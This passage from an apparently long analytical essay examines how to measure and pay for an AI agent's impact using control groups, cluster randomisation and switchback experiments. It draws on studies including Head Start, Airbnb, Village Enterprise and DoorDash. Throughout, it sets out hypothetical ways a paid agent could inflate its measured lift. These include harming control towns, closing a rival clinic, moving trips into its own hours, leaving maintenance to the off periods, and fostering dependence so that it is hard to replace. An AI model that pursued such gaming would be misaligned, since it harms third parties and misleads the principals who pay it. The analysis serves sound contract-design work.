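If Head Start is exactly as good as the other preschools, the first gain is zero and the second is about 0.37. If all the other preschools closed, the children who would have used them would stay at home instead. Assuming those children benefit from Head Start as much as the others do, the measured gain would rise by half, from 0.247 to 0.37, even though Head Start had not improved.

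Substitutes can also make a programme look less useful to the government than it is. Kline and Walters calculate that Head Start's benefits are nearly twice its costs if the public money it saves at other preschools is counted, but that it roughly breaks even without those savings. When a child leaves another preschool for Head Start, the vacated place may go to a child who would otherwise have been at home. That spillover would be good, but it would reduce the measured lift if the second child were in the control group.

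A poverty experiment in South India shows a similar pattern. Morduch, Ravi and Bauchet found that a programme to help very poor households start a new livelihood had no lasting net effect (summarised in *Our Research*, a list from NYU's development institute, DRI). The households had given up wage work to take part, and the new income replaced the old. A very similar programme made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where wage work was a less attractive alternative.

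In all these cases the lift was low because people had somewhere else to go. A low lift can still be the right number for a decision. Kline and Walters show that if other preschools have room for everyone who wants a place, a government deciding whether to offer more places should use the average gain over whatever each child would otherwise have done. The measure becomes a problem when the party that is paid for the lift can affect the alternatives.

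Suppose a charity in the city runs a CV clinic, which the agent's clients don't need. Among the 2,000 people in the control group, 600 use it, and it raises their chance of finding work from 37% to 47%. The other 1,400 find work at a rate of 37%, so the overall control rate is 40%.

| | Clients in work | Control group in work | Lift | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic open | 46% | 40% | 6 points | $480,000 |
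| Clinic closed | 46% | 37% | 9 points | $720,000 |

The closure puts 60 people out of work and adds $240,000 to the agent's pay. The previous section described a company that profits by neglecting a default service it runs itself. Here the service belongs to someone else, so the problem would not appear in the company's maintenance records.

The agent might cause the closure simply by being popular. If 30% of the register used the clinic before the agent arrived, the clinic had 3,000 visitors. It now has 600, and if its costs are mostly rent and salaries, the cost per visitor has risen fivefold. A sensible funder might close the clinic. The company could encourage this by truthfully pointing out that demand has collapsed. It could also hire the clinic's best adviser, or persuade large employers to take applications only through the agent, and it would have an ordinary commercial reason for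 either.

Referrals can have the same effect while the clinic stays open. If the clinic has only 600 places, the agent could fill them all with its own clients, and each referral would look like thorough service. Those clients already have the agent's help, so the clinic might raise their chance of a job by only one percentage point, which would add six jobs. Meanwhile, 60 control people would miss out on work because they lost the clinic's help. The agent would gain $246,000, and the city would have 54 fewer people in jobs.

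The closest substitute for an AI agent may be another AI system. People in the control group can ask a general-purpose chatbot to improve a CV or help them practise for an interview. As free chatbots get better at this, the measured lift will shrink even if the agent works as well as ever. A company that offers both a free chatbot and the paid agent would have a reason to remove job-search features from the free version. It might do this anyway to sell subscriptions, so its motive would be hard to establish.

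A company may also ask the office to exclude control people who used another service, arguing that the agent should be compared with no help at all. In the example, this would remove the 600 clinic users and raise the measured lift from six points to nine, even with the clinic still open. Nine points would be a reasonable estimate for a city with no clinic if clinic users and non-users were otherwise alike, but they often aren't, since people who seek out help may be more motivated or more desperate. In this city, where the clinic is open, the agent adds six points, so the office should pay for six.

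## Randomise whole clusters instead of individuals

In most of the cases so far, treated people affected the control group because the two groups lived side by side. They applied for the same vacancies, used the same clinic and caught the same infections. A principal can reduce this contact with cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, such as villages, schools or towns, to treatment or control.

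Suppose the employment office covers 50 towns, each with 200 people on the register. It could give the agent to 80% of the people on the register in every town, as before. Or it could pick 40 towns at random, give the agent to everyone on the register there, and leave the other ten with the ordinary service. Ana and Ben, who want the same warehouse job, would then both have the agent or both go without it. The second design takes four steps.

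1. Map who can affect whom. For jobseekers, the office might use records of who applied for the same vacancies.

2. Cut the map into groups with few ties between them.

3. Assign the groups at random, and offer the agent to everyone eligible in the treated groups and nobody in the others.

4. Compare the average outcome in the treated groups, including people who turned the agent down, with the average in the control groups.

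In the French job-search study, most of the gain in stable work disappeared when Crépon and his colleagues took the comparison group from areas without the programme instead of from the same areas as the participants.

### How much interference clusters remove

A simple model shows what clustering does to the lift. Let tᵢ be 1 if person *i* has the agent and 0 if not, and let sᵢ be the share of that person's rivals who have it. Then

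Yᵢ = αᵢ + βtᵢ + δsᵢ

where αᵢ is the result without any agent, β is the direct effect of having it, and δ is the effect of all one's rivals having it. In the employment office's first example, the agent raised the clients' employment rate by four points and lowered the control group's by two. The model reproduces this if β is 6 points, δ is −2.5 points and 80% of everyone's rivals have the agent. If everyone had the agent, employment would rise by β + δ, or 3.5 points.

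Let k be the share of a person's rivals who live in their town, with the other rivals spread evenly across the region.

| Share of rivals in the same town (k) | Change in treated towns | Change in control towns | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.0 points | −2.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | +3.75 | −1.0 | 4.75 |
| 80% | +3.6 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| 100% | +3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The lift is β + δk. If no rivals live in the same town, the office pays for six points, the same as when it randomised individuals. If all of them do, it pays for 3.5 points, the amount it would gain by giving the agent to everyone.

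*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this. In a linear model like the one above, clustering never makes the bias worse, however badly the clusters are drawn, as long as all the direct effects have the same sign and all the spillovers have the same sign. Clustering can remove most of the bias if the clusters are good, but it removes almost none if they are random.

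The condition about signs matters when an agent affects people in several ways. Suppose clients take jobs from rivals, which lowers untreated people's outcomes by up to 2.5 points, but also pass on tips to friends, which raises them by up to 2.5 points. The two spillovers happen to cancel, so comparing individuals gives the right answer of six points. If the office then draws clusters that keep rivals together but scatter friends, it removes only the harmful spillover from the control group. The measured lift falls to 3.5 points, and the agent is underpaid by more than 40%.

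### Cutting the map

To draw useful clusters, a principal needs to know how participants affect one another. Holtz and his co-authors checked whether Airbnb hosts do so by watching and copying competitors' prices. In the month before the experiment, only about a fifth of hosts searched even once in their own area, and about a fifth looked at another listing there. The researchers concluded that hosts mainly affect one another through guests, who compare several listings and book one.

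They therefore grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same session. A model turned the viewing records into 16 numbers for each listing, giving similar numbers to listings that guests often viewed together. An algorithm then split the listings in two, split each half again, and kept splitting until the groups were small. The researchers chose the level of splitting that gave clusters of up to 1,000 listings.

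When the map is a network, with a line between any two units that can affect each other, the method is called graph cluster randomisation. Ugander and co-authors proposed it in 2013 for experiments on social networks. Holtz and Aral adapted it to a marketplace, using 8,855 Airbnb listings in and around Miami. They drew a line between two listings if they were within a mile of each other, offered the same type of room, and could take the same number of guests, give or take one. This produced about 1.5 million lines. They then divided the listings into 169 clusters, averaging 52 listings each, using an algorithm designed to keep many lines within clusters and few between them.

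An employment office could form clusters by linking any two people who had applied for the same vacancy in the past year. The clusters might follow occupations more than towns, because two nurses who live 20 miles apart may compete for the same jobs, unlike a nurse and a welder on the same street.

Clusters are hard to define because each kind of influence connects different people. Clusters based on occupation keep rivals together but separate friends who share tips and neighbours who use the same CV clinic. To keep all these people together, the office would need larger clusters and would have fewer to randomise.

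### The price in precision

People in the same town tend to have similar results, because they depend on the same employers and bus routes. Two hundred people from one town therefore provide less information than 200 people from all over the region. If outcomes have variance σ² and any two people in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over m people in that cluster is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

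The variance of the total for m people is the sum of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing by m² gives this formula. The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a comparison between groups. With 21 people per village and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, so those 21 people provide as much information as about ten unrelated people.

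The design effect can be much larger in big clusters. The table shows it for the employment office, which pays $80,000 per point of lift.

| Design | Design effect | Standard error of the lift | Standard error of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 individuals | 1 | 1.2 points | $98,000 |
| 50 towns of 200, ρ = 0.01 | 3 | 2.1 points | $170,000 |
| 50 towns of 200, ρ = 0.05 | 11 | 4.1 points | $325,000 |

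In the last row, the random error in the payment is larger than the $280,000 the agent would deserve for a true gain of 3.5 points.

Surveying more people in each cluster has diminishing returns. In the village example, interviewing 70 people per village instead of 21 would take more than three times the work, but would raise the information from each village only from about ten unrelated people's worth to about 16. Total information grows in proportion to the number of villages. A principal can also sort clusters into similar pairs and treat one at random from each pair, which removes some of the differences between places from the comparison.

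Holtz and Aral measured this trade-off in a simulation where 1,000 travellers booked the Miami listings one after another. They tested a policy that made hosts lower their prices. The simulation also let them compute the true effect by applying the policy to every listing. Clustering, with matched pairs, reduced the bias by as much as 62%. But it raised the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error, by as much as 75%. A single clustered experiment could therefore give an estimate further from the true effect than the biased comparison of individuals would.

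They also tried counting only listings whose neighbours mostly had the same assignment, with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 95%. This removed a little more of the bias in some versions but made both bias and variance worse in others.

A firm that wants one good estimate might reasonably keep the biased design. The case for clustering is stronger when the estimate sets a payment, because an agent can earn more by increasing the bias, while random error doesn't reward any particular behaviour. Random error also averages out over many contracts. But a company that bears this much risk will ask for a higher price, which a small principal with one contract may not be able to afford.

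### What clustering changed on Airbnb

In March 2019, Airbnb tested both designs at once. It randomly put a quarter of the clusters into an ordinary experiment, in which each listing had its own random assignment. In the other three-quarters, all the listings in a cluster had the same assignment. The treatment raised the fee that guests paid on long-established listings, and the control condition lowered it. The test lasted six days and covered 2.6 million of these listings.

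Higher fees reduced bookings per listing by an estimated 0.345 in the individual design and 0.277 in the clustered one. Airbnb had the researchers multiply the booking figures by an undisclosed constant, so only the ratio is meaningful. The estimates probably differ because guests in the individual design often saw more expensive and cheaper listings together and switched to the cheaper ones. If Airbnb had raised every fee, guests would have had less opportunity to switch.

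The gap is 19.76% of the individual estimate, with a margin of error of 9.06 percentage points. The April 2020 preprint by Holtz and colleagues put it at 32.60%, with a margin of 12.93 points. An earlier section's figure of about a third comes from the preprint and should be replaced with the published one. The preprint analysed 4.6 million listings, including newer ones whose fees did not change, and the published paper left out the newer ones. This may explain part of the drop, because when older listings become more expensive, newer ones nearby gain bookings, and only the clustered design includes those gains in the treatment effect.

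On the published figures, a payment based on the individual comparison would have been about 25% too high. The true excess is probably larger, because some competing listings were in different clusters. Clustering seemed to remove more of the bias where the clusters matched guests' viewing habits well (26%) than where they matched poorly (15%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Clustering also reduced precision. The clustered part of the experiment had three times as many listings as the individually randomised part but almost the same standard error, which implies a design effect of about 2.6. With an average of 328 listings per cluster, a within-cluster correlation of only about 0.005 would produce that.

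The preprint reports a second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts. It also covered more than four million listings, but many hosts ignored the suggestions, so the effect was small. Interference appeared to account for 54% of the estimate from individual randomisation, but the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for none. Few principals could run a larger test, so if an agent's effect is modest, they may be unable to tell whether clustering has corrected the payment.

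### A bond that paid on the difference between villages

Under the Village Enterprise bond, funders paid for a lift in welfare, measured by comparing randomly assigned clusters. Village Enterprise, a charity, trains people to run a small business, puts them into groups of three, gives most groups $150 in two instalments, and mentors them for about a year. Nine investors advanced $2.325 million for the work, and the charity was to repay them from the funders' payments for results.

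IDinsight, the evaluator, describes the design in the findings listed by the Government Outcomes Lab. The charity listed villages and the water sources, trading centres and cattle dips that each one used. IDinsight selected villages with at least 70 households. To keep them separate in daily life, it allowed no two study villages to share a water source. Study villages also could not share a trading centre in Kenya or a cattle dip in Uganda.

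The charity then gave each of its business mentors a pair of villages, and its staff worked with local leaders to identify the poorest households in both. IDinsight waited until this was done before choosing at random which village in each of the 241 pairs would get the programme, so the charity could not steer weaker villages into the control group.

Several details protected the comparison. IDinsight collected the final data itself. It drew the households to interview, 21 from each village, only at the end, so nobody could have known in advance whose results would count. The treated average covered everyone offered the programme, including the 4% who did not take it up.

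Treated households consumed $9.88 a month more than control households and owned $40.49 more in assets. The standard errors were $1.70 and $13.64. The amended contract turned the consumption figure into a payment per household:

Payment = (c × m − a₀) + c/s

Here c is the monthly effect on consumption, m is the average time since households received their grants (24.3 months), a₀ is the average grant ($77.14), and s is a monthly discount rate of 0.83%. The part in brackets is the value of the extra consumption up to the survey minus the grant, which the funders had already reimbursed. The last term is the value of all future extra consumption, assuming the effect lasts for ever. This version of the formula applied if treated households had at least as many assets as control households.

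The formula gave $1,348 per household, but the contract capped the payment at $265 per household. It also capped the total the charity could receive at $4,280,618, and the funders had already paid about $1.79 million of that for grants and running costs. That left at most $2.49 million, or $169 for each of the 14,772 households offered the programme.

| Measured effect on consumption, per month | Payment per household under the formula | Total after the caps |
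|---|---|---|
| $0.53 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.00 | $67 | $0.99 million |
| $1.70 | $168 | $2.48 million |
| $2.70 | $312 | $2.49 million |
| $9.88 | $1,348 | $2.49 million |

The table also shows how much a fall in control consumption would have raised the payment. Each extra dollar a month in the measured gap added $144.30 per treated household (24.3 + 1/s) to the payment, or about $2.1 million in total. If one of the 16,870 eligible households in the control villages had consumed a dollar a month less, the expected payment would have risen by about $126 before the caps.

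The size of that number comes from the assumption about time. IDinsight asked about food over the past week and other spending over the past month or year, but the formula assumed the gap had been the same since the grants and would never close. A temporary drop in consumption in the control villages at the time of the survey would have counted as permanent.

In practice, the overall cap removed this incentive. The payment stopped rising once the effect passed about $1.70 a month, and the measured effect was almost six times that. If control households had consumed $8 a month more, the charity would still have received the same amount.

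The cap worked because the programme did so well. If the true effect had been around $1, every cent of the gap would have changed the payment. Chance would have affected it too, because the payment varied only over the range from $0.53 to $1.70, which was narrower than one standard error.

The incentive was different while the programme was running. Under the original contract, the value of future consumption depended on how much of the grant households still held as assets. Given the assets IDinsight later measured, each extra dollar a month would have added about $52 per treated household, and the payment would have stopped rising once the increase reached about $5.50 a month. The amended contract took effect in January 2021, after the last group of households had finished, so it could not have influenced how the charity ran the programme.

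The funders and the charity negotiated the amendment because of the COVID-19 pandemic. An unnamed stakeholder at one funder objected that the payment no longer matched the best estimate of the programme's impact and that investors were taking much less risk, according to *Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond* (2022), a case study for another funder, the British foreign ministry (FCDO).

Village Enterprise knew a lot about its control group. It had listed the villages, its staff had identified the poorest households, and each mentor knew which village was the comparison for the one they served. Neither the evaluation nor the case study reports any attempt to hold the control villages back. Most of the staff interviewed, especially field staff, thought it was wrong to assess poor people's needs and then leave them without help. Some avoided telling villages that they had not been selected,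 or stopped visiting because people kept asking when the support would come. An AI agent might know just as much about its control group but not share the staff's discomfort.

Effects also crossed village boundaries. In focus groups with people from the bond and from the charity's other programmes, several said that jealous neighbours from villages left out of the programme had insulted them. One person said that people who could not take part had stolen from a kiosk, and others had lent money or goods to those left out. Most of this would have had little effect on average consumption.

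A more serious gap in the design is that it misses losses to people whom nobody surveyed. About 60% of the new businesses were in retail. Three women in Uganda opened a shop selling soap, sugar and salt, which saved villagers a trip to the market but probably took some sales from traders there. Separating the villages kept such losses out of the control group, but the losses did not affect the payment if the traders were not among the poorest households in a study village.

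An earlier bond in the Indian state of Rajasthan, from 2015 to 2018, also used randomly assigned villages. It paid the charity Educate Girls mostly for how much more children learned in its villages than in control villages. A fifth of the payment depended on how many out-of-school girls enrolled, with no control group, so harming anyone else could not increase that part. Displacement was also less of a worry than in East Africa, because a child who learns to read doesn't take anything from a child in another village.

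### What an agent could still do on purpose

Clustering reduces accidental contact between the two groups, but it leaves the payment formula unchanged. With 40 treated towns and 10 control towns, the office still pays $1,000 for each job a treated person gains and $4,000 for each job a control person loses. Clustering does change which of the agent's actions affect one group without the other.

| What happens | Individuals randomised in every town | In a treated town | In a control town |
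|---|---|---|---|
| A client takes a job from a random local rival | +$1,000 on average | $0 | +$5,000 |
| Five random local jobseekers gain work | $0 on average | +$5,000 | −$20,000 |
| Five random local jobseekers lose work | $0 on average | −$5,000 | +$20,000 |

The column for treated towns is what a principal would want. The agent earns nothing for moving a job from one local person to another and the full amount for anything that helps the whole town, such as the free guide to employers, which earned it nothing before.

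The last column is worse than under individual randomisation. When clients and controls live in the same towns, an agent that does damage indiscriminately hurts four clients for every control, and its gains and losses cancel out, so it has to single out controls to profit. In a control town, everyone is in the control group, so even indiscriminate damage raises the agent's pay. For example, the agent might persuade an employer to hold its recruitment day elsewhere. It knows which towns it doesn't serve, so it doesn't need a list of names.

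This kind of harm could be hard to notice. If 20 people in one control town lose their jobs, the town's employment rate falls by ten points and the control average falls by one, which adds $80,000 to the agent's pay. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of employment rates across towns of this size would be about 11 points, so a fall of ten points would look ordinary. The office could leave 20 towns unserved and wait until the contract ends to pick ten of them at random as controls. The agent would then have an even chance of earning nothing from harming one town, but ten more towns would go without the agent.

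The agent can also undo the clustering by sending clients to jobs in control towns. It earns $5,000 when a client takes a job that someone in a control town would have got, but nothing when a client takes a job in their own town from another client. Even an agent that has never seen the map could learn from its payments that placements in certain towns pay more. If clients start to compete mainly in control towns, the old application records no longer show who competes with whom. The office can check for this by comparing where clients found work before and after the launch. A large shift towards control towns would be a warning, although those towns may have had more vacancies.

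Grouping people by town does even less to contain an agent's effects when the work happens online. People in all 50 towns can apply for the same remote customer-service job, and an agent can submit applications far faster than they can. If most of the competition moves to remote jobs, k falls towards zero and the lift rises back towards six points, without any client travelling. A public chatbot, advertisement or review site can also affect people in every town. A rule about wells and cattle dips was a sensible way to keep Village Enterprise's villages apart because its mentors had to travel to a village to have much effect on it.

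## Switch the agent on and off over time

Clusters help only if the agent's effects mostly stay inside them. When everyone shares one market, a principal can compare periods of time instead of groups of people. In a switchback, the whole population has the agent in some periods, chosen at random, and goes without it in the others. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to dairy research in the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists alternated the diets of individual cows and compared their milk yields.

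The employment office would struggle to use a switchback because it waits six months for its results. Suppose a city runs vans that take disabled residents to appointments and shops, and hires an AI agent to take requests, assign vans and plan routes. If the agent served a random half of the passengers, it could raise its measured lift by sending them the nearest vans and leaving the others waiting. In a switchback, the agent runs the whole fleet in an "on" hour, and the city's own dispatchers run it in an "off" hour. The lift is the average number of trips completed in on hours minus the average in off hours. Giving one passenger a van that would have gone to another no longer raises the lift, because both passengers' trips count towards the same hour.

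The delivery company DoorDash has used this design for similar reasons. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018), in *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash*, give the example of a higher delivery fee for times when couriers are scarce. If only half the customers paid it, the other half would also get faster deliveries, since everyone shares the same couriers. DoorDash therefore applied one rule to a whole region at a time and chose the rule at random for each region and each period, usually 30 minutes.

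### Choosing the periods

Shorter periods give the principal more random draws, which makes the estimate more precise, but they also put more of the activity close to a switch, where one period affects the next. DoorDash makes this point in another post and adds that smaller regions have the same drawback at their borders.

The schedule should be random because demand follows daily and weekly cycles. If the city switched at six every morning and evening, the agent might get all the days and the dispatchers all the nights. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, Chin and Taylor, 2024) lists four sources of error: such cycles, carryover, correlation between neighbouring periods, and other experiments running at the same time.

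Carryover is an effect of one period's treatment on outcomes in later periods. For example, the agent might leave the vans well or badly placed for the next hour's requests. The usual precaution is to discard data from just after each switch, but how much to discard depends on how long the carryover lasts.

### When carryover lasts a known time

Let wₜ be 1 if the agent is on in hour *t* and 0 if it is off. In principle, the trips completed in that hour, Yₜ, could depend on the whole schedule. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, narrow this down with two assumptions. Future assignments have no effect on present outcomes, and carryover lasts at most m hours, so that

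Yₜ(w₁, …, w_T) = Yₜ(wₜ₋ₘ, …, wₜ).

The goal is to estimate the average of Yₜ(1, …, 1) − Yₜ(0, …, 0), the difference between leaving the agent on and leaving it off. An hour helps estimate this only if the agent had the same setting in that hour and in the m hours before it. The estimator uses only those hours, and gives more weight to an hour whose run of identical settings was less likely to occur.

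More frequent switching therefore gives more independent draws but leaves fewer usable hours. Bojinov and his co-authors look for the schedule that minimizes the worst-case expected squared error, given a limit on how large outcomes can be. If the carryover lasts m hours, the best schedule tosses a fair coin every m hours, except that the first and last periods last 2m hours. With 12 hours and a two-hour carryover, the city would toss the coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. In a simulation with 120 periods and a two-period carryover, tossing the coin every period instead raised the worst-case squared error by about a quarter.

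Choosing on and off hours with a fair coin also suits a contract that pays for lift. If off hours were only a small share of the time, the agent would earn as much from one trip lost in an off hour as from several extra trips in on hours, as with a small holdout.

Bojinov and colleagues provide two ways to judge whether a measured effect could be due to chance. In the first, the city draws thousands of alternative schedules, recalculates the lift for each with the recorded outcomes unchanged, and sees how often the lift is as large as the one it measured. This test of whether the agent had any effect at all is exact, even if the city is wrong about m. The second method uses a normal approximation and a deliberately cautious estimate of the variance to give a margin of error for the average effect.

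The estimate itself does depend on m. In a simulation with a true effect of nine and a two-period carryover, assuming one period gave an average estimate of about six. Assuming three periods gave the right average, but with 50% more variance. So it is safer to overestimate how long carryover lasts than to underestimate it. The city could also run experiments under two assumptions about carryover length and compare the results, but to tell two values apart, Bojinov and his co-authors recommend collecting data for more than 100 times the carryover length. That takes less than a week if carryover lasts an hour, but about two years if it lasts a week.

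### When carryover fades gradually

Carryover often has no definite end. Hu and Wager assume instead that the influence of past assignments shrinks exponentially. If the city keeps all the data, the error of the ordinary on-off comparison can't be guaranteed to fall faster than one over the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment about eight times as long. If the city discards enough data after each switch, the error can fall almost as fast as one over the square root, and halving it takes an experiment only a little more than four times as long.

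This improvement requires the agent's effect to be about the same in the discarded time as in the rest. If every period began at rush hour, discarding the first hour would remove rush hour from the comparison. Hu and Wager therefore offer a corrected estimator. When the coin gives the same result twice in a row, the setting doesn't change, so the start of the second period is free of recent carryover from the other setting. The estimator keeps those early hours and counts them about double, to make up for the early hours it discards after a switch.

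A test of these methods used a ride-sharing simulator based on New York taxi records. It compared two rules for pooling rides, with a possible switch between them every 67 minutes for about four and a half days.

| Time discarded from each period | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 2.60 | 13.65 |
| First 13 minutes | 0.56 | 2.69 | 7.46 |
| First 27 minutes | 0.16 | 2.88 | 8.26 |

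Discarding 13 minutes removed most of the bias and nearly halved the squared error. Discarding twice as much removed more bias but lost too much data to be worthwhile. The corrected estimator did about as well as simple discarding, with a mean squared error of 7.66 when the cut-off was 13 minutes.

### Switching in several places at once

DoorDash's separate draws for each region combine a switchback with cluster randomisation. In *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference*, Jia, Kallus and Yu (2023) prove that the upper bound on the combined design's squared error is roughly the product of the bounds for the two designs on their own. If switching alone cut the squared error to a tenth of some starting value, and clustering alone did the same, the combination would cut it to about a hundredth, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. This requires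 effects to fade quickly and the map of who affects whom to divide into good clusters. Jia, Kallus and Yu recommend a pure switchback if everyone competes with everyone. They recommend clusters that never switch if effects last as long as the experiment, because customers leave for good or patients die.

More recent papers study how to get more precise estimates from a small number of places. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the analysis by Bojinov and his co-authors to many units, each with its own coin tosses. In *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues choose each period's assignment so that the places with and without the treatment have similar past outcomes. When carryover lasts one period, they balance past outcomes separately among places that had the treatment in the previous period and those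 that did not. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) derives how unequal cluster sizes affect precision, which matters if two big cities account for most of the trips.

These designs assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Under Zeng et al.'s method, a paid agent that knows the past outcomes and some of the assignments might be able to guess at other assignments in the schedule.

### Moving trips from off hours to on hours

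Suppose the fleet completes 100 trips an hour with or without the agent, and on and off hours alternate. In each on hour, the agent persuades ten passengers who booked for the next hour to travel early. On hours then have 110 trips and off hours have 90. The measured lift is 20 trips an hour, but the true effect is zero, because an agent that ran the fleet all the time would have no off hours to take trips from. If the city pays $5 for each trip the agent appears to add, it would pay $100,000 over 1,000 on hours.

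Hiding the schedule from the agent is only a partial fix. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent is on each hour, and the agent learns the result only when the hour begins. When it brings a trip forward into an on hour, half the time that trip would otherwise have happened in an off hour, and the agent earns $10. The other half of the time, the trip would have happened in another on hour, and the agent earns nothing. It therefore earns $5 on average, the same as for a trip that nobody would otherwise have made.

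The next table gives the false lift under several rules, if the agent can move ten trips an hour but only by one hour.

| Rule | Agent doesn't know the next period | Agent knows the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour periods in strict alternation | (it always knows) | 20 |
| One-hour periods, coin toss | 10 | 10 |
| Ten-hour periods, coin toss | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-hour periods, first hour discarded | 1.1 | 1.1 |
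| Ten-hour periods, Hu and Wager's corrected estimator | 0 | 0.5 |

Longer periods help because the agent gains nothing by moving a trip within an on period, and it can move trips from the next period only into the last hour of the current one. Discarding the first hour of each period makes the problem slightly worse, because the city still counts the hour that gained the trips but not the hour that lost them. The corrected estimator counts some of those losses, since it includes the first hour of an on period that follows another on period. If the agent doesn't know whether the next period will be on or off, the losses cancel the gains exactly.

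If the agent can move trips further in time, for example by persuading people to do Thursday's shopping on Wednesday, the false lift with ten-hour periods goes back up to ten, even with the corrected estimator. Week-long periods would cut the false lift to about 1.4, but 2,000 hours contain only 12 weeks, which is too few draws for a precise estimate.

The city can also test for the shifting directly. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) provides a test of whether future assignments affect present outcomes. This could catch an agent that knows the schedule, because the agent's on hours would be busier just before an off hour. The paper's separate test for carryover beyond a chosen limit could catch an agent that brings trips forward without knowing the schedule, if the missing trips fall outside that limit. Periods of random length, the subject of *Spectral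 Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), would also make it harder for the agent to tell when a switch is possible.

Nor does the agent have to persuade anyone if people wait for it of their own accord. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024), in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, model a shop that alternates at random between its normal price and a small discount. Some buyers who arrive at the normal price wait for the discount, which lowers sales in one kind of period and raises them in the other. If the discount appears with probability q, and each period of waiting multiplies a buyer's net benefit by γ, the shop overstates how strongly demand responds to price by a factor of

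1 + qγ/(1 − γ)

when it counts only purchases that buyers make on arrival. With q at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the factor is 5.5. If the shop counts delayed purchases too, the factor is 11.

The buyers in this model know how often discounts come but not when, and that is enough to make some of them wait. Wu and colleagues prove that if the shop doesn't know how patient its buyers are, no analysis of data from two prices can determine how much they care about price, however long the experiment lasts. A large gap in sales could come from buyers' sensitivity to price or from their willingness to wait. Adding a third price solves the problem. If the three prices are equally spaced, waiting distorts the gap in sales between the top two prices twice as much as the gap between the bottom two, so the shop can calculate the distortion and subtract it.

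Passengers with a complicated journey might likewise wait until an hour when the agent is on. The city has no obvious equivalent of a third price, because it would need a version of the agent whose advantage over the dispatchers was a known fraction of the full agent's.

### Leaving costs for the off hours

An agent can produce the same 110 and 90 by postponing necessary work. Suppose the vans are electric, and the fleet normally makes ten fewer trips an hour because of charging. If the agent lets the batteries run down during on hours, the dispatchers have to do all the charging during off hours.

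Kastelman and Ramesh describe how this can happen without bad intent. An algorithm that tends not to assign long deliveries will look fast because it leaves them for the control periods. They recommend checking whether the treatment and control periods each contain the expected share of deliveries. The city could also attribute each request to the hour when the passenger made it, so that any request the agent left unanswered would count against it.

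Longer periods make the agent do more of the work it could otherwise leave to the dispatchers. A van that needs charging every eight hours can't get through a day-long on period without it. But brakes may go months without servicing, so the agent could put off that work until an off period, whatever schedule the city chose. If the agent doesn't know the schedule, some of the work it postpones will fall in its own later hours, though on average it still profits. Discarding data from just after each switch leaves out the dispatchers' charging but still counts the extra trips the agent made by not charging. It is better to record the state of the fleet at every switch, including battery levels, locations, overdue repairs and unanswered requests, and adjust the score for any change.

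The same mechanism penalises an agent that leaves things in good order. Hu and Wager compare a dispatch rule that always sends the nearest worker with one that keeps workers in places where customers will soon need them. After a switch, the nearest-worker rule starts with well-placed workers and does unusually well for a while, so the ordinary comparison can severely understate the value of the better rule. An agent paid on that comparison would earn more by leaving the vans in the wrong places. Discarding the time just after each switch does help here, because the dispatchers' score then excludes the hours they spend moving the vans back.

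### When people come to depend on the agent

People who rely on an agent may do worse without it than if they had never had it. Suppose the fleet completed 100 trips an hour before the agent arrived. A year later, the fleet completes 104 an hour when the agent is on but only 92 when it is off, because the dispatchers are out of practice and the best of them have left. The agent has added four trips an hour when it is on, but the city pays for 12, the difference between on and off hours.

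The 12 trips an hour are what the city would lose if it withdrew the agent now, but the city gained at most four an hour by hiring it. Paying the agent based on the 12 gives it a reason to make itself hard to replace. It could keep passengers' regular bookings in a form the dispatchers can't use, or make all the difficult decisions itself so that the dispatchers never learn to make them.

Hiding the schedule from the agent doesn't prevent this, because the agent profits from people's lost skills in every off period, whenever it comes. Discarding the first few hours of data from each off period helps if people only need time to readjust, but lost skills take longer than that to return. Longer off periods give people more time to recover, but if the on periods are lengthened too, people also have more time to forget.

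Hu and Wager's model excludes effects that accumulate or persist, so their results don't apply here. Tests for carryover may also miss dependence, because they compare periods with different recent histories, and once the dispatchers have lost their skills, every off period is equally affected. The city would do better to compare off hours with its records from before the agent arrived, or with a similar city that has never had the agent. A steady fall in off-hour results that didn't occur in the other city would suggest dependence, although it could also be due to staff leaving for other reasons. No published switchback appears to have measured dependence on an AI agent.

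### Which kinds of welfare suit the design

A switchback works best when the agent's effect appears within a period and disappears soon after the agent stops.

| Outcome | What happens when the agent is off | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for a van | Returns to its usual level within hours | Yes |
| Taking medicine on the right day | Some people keep the habit and others forget | Perhaps, with periods of several weeks |
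| Having a job | Most people who found work stay in it | No |
| Health | Vaccinated people stay protected, and damage from a stroke may be permanent | No |
| Skills | People keep much of what they learned | No |
| Savings | The money stays in the account | No |

In the last four rows, the benefits of real help last into the off periods, so the lift understates them. The agent would therefore have a reason to choose help that creates dependence. If it teaches someone to manage their own bills, that person does better in both on and off weeks, and the agent earns almost nothing. If it pays the bills itself, the person does well only while it is on, so the city pays the agent more.

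Savings could be measured by weekly deposits instead of the balance, so that the result can change from week to week. But the agent could then schedule each month's transfer for a week when it is switched on.

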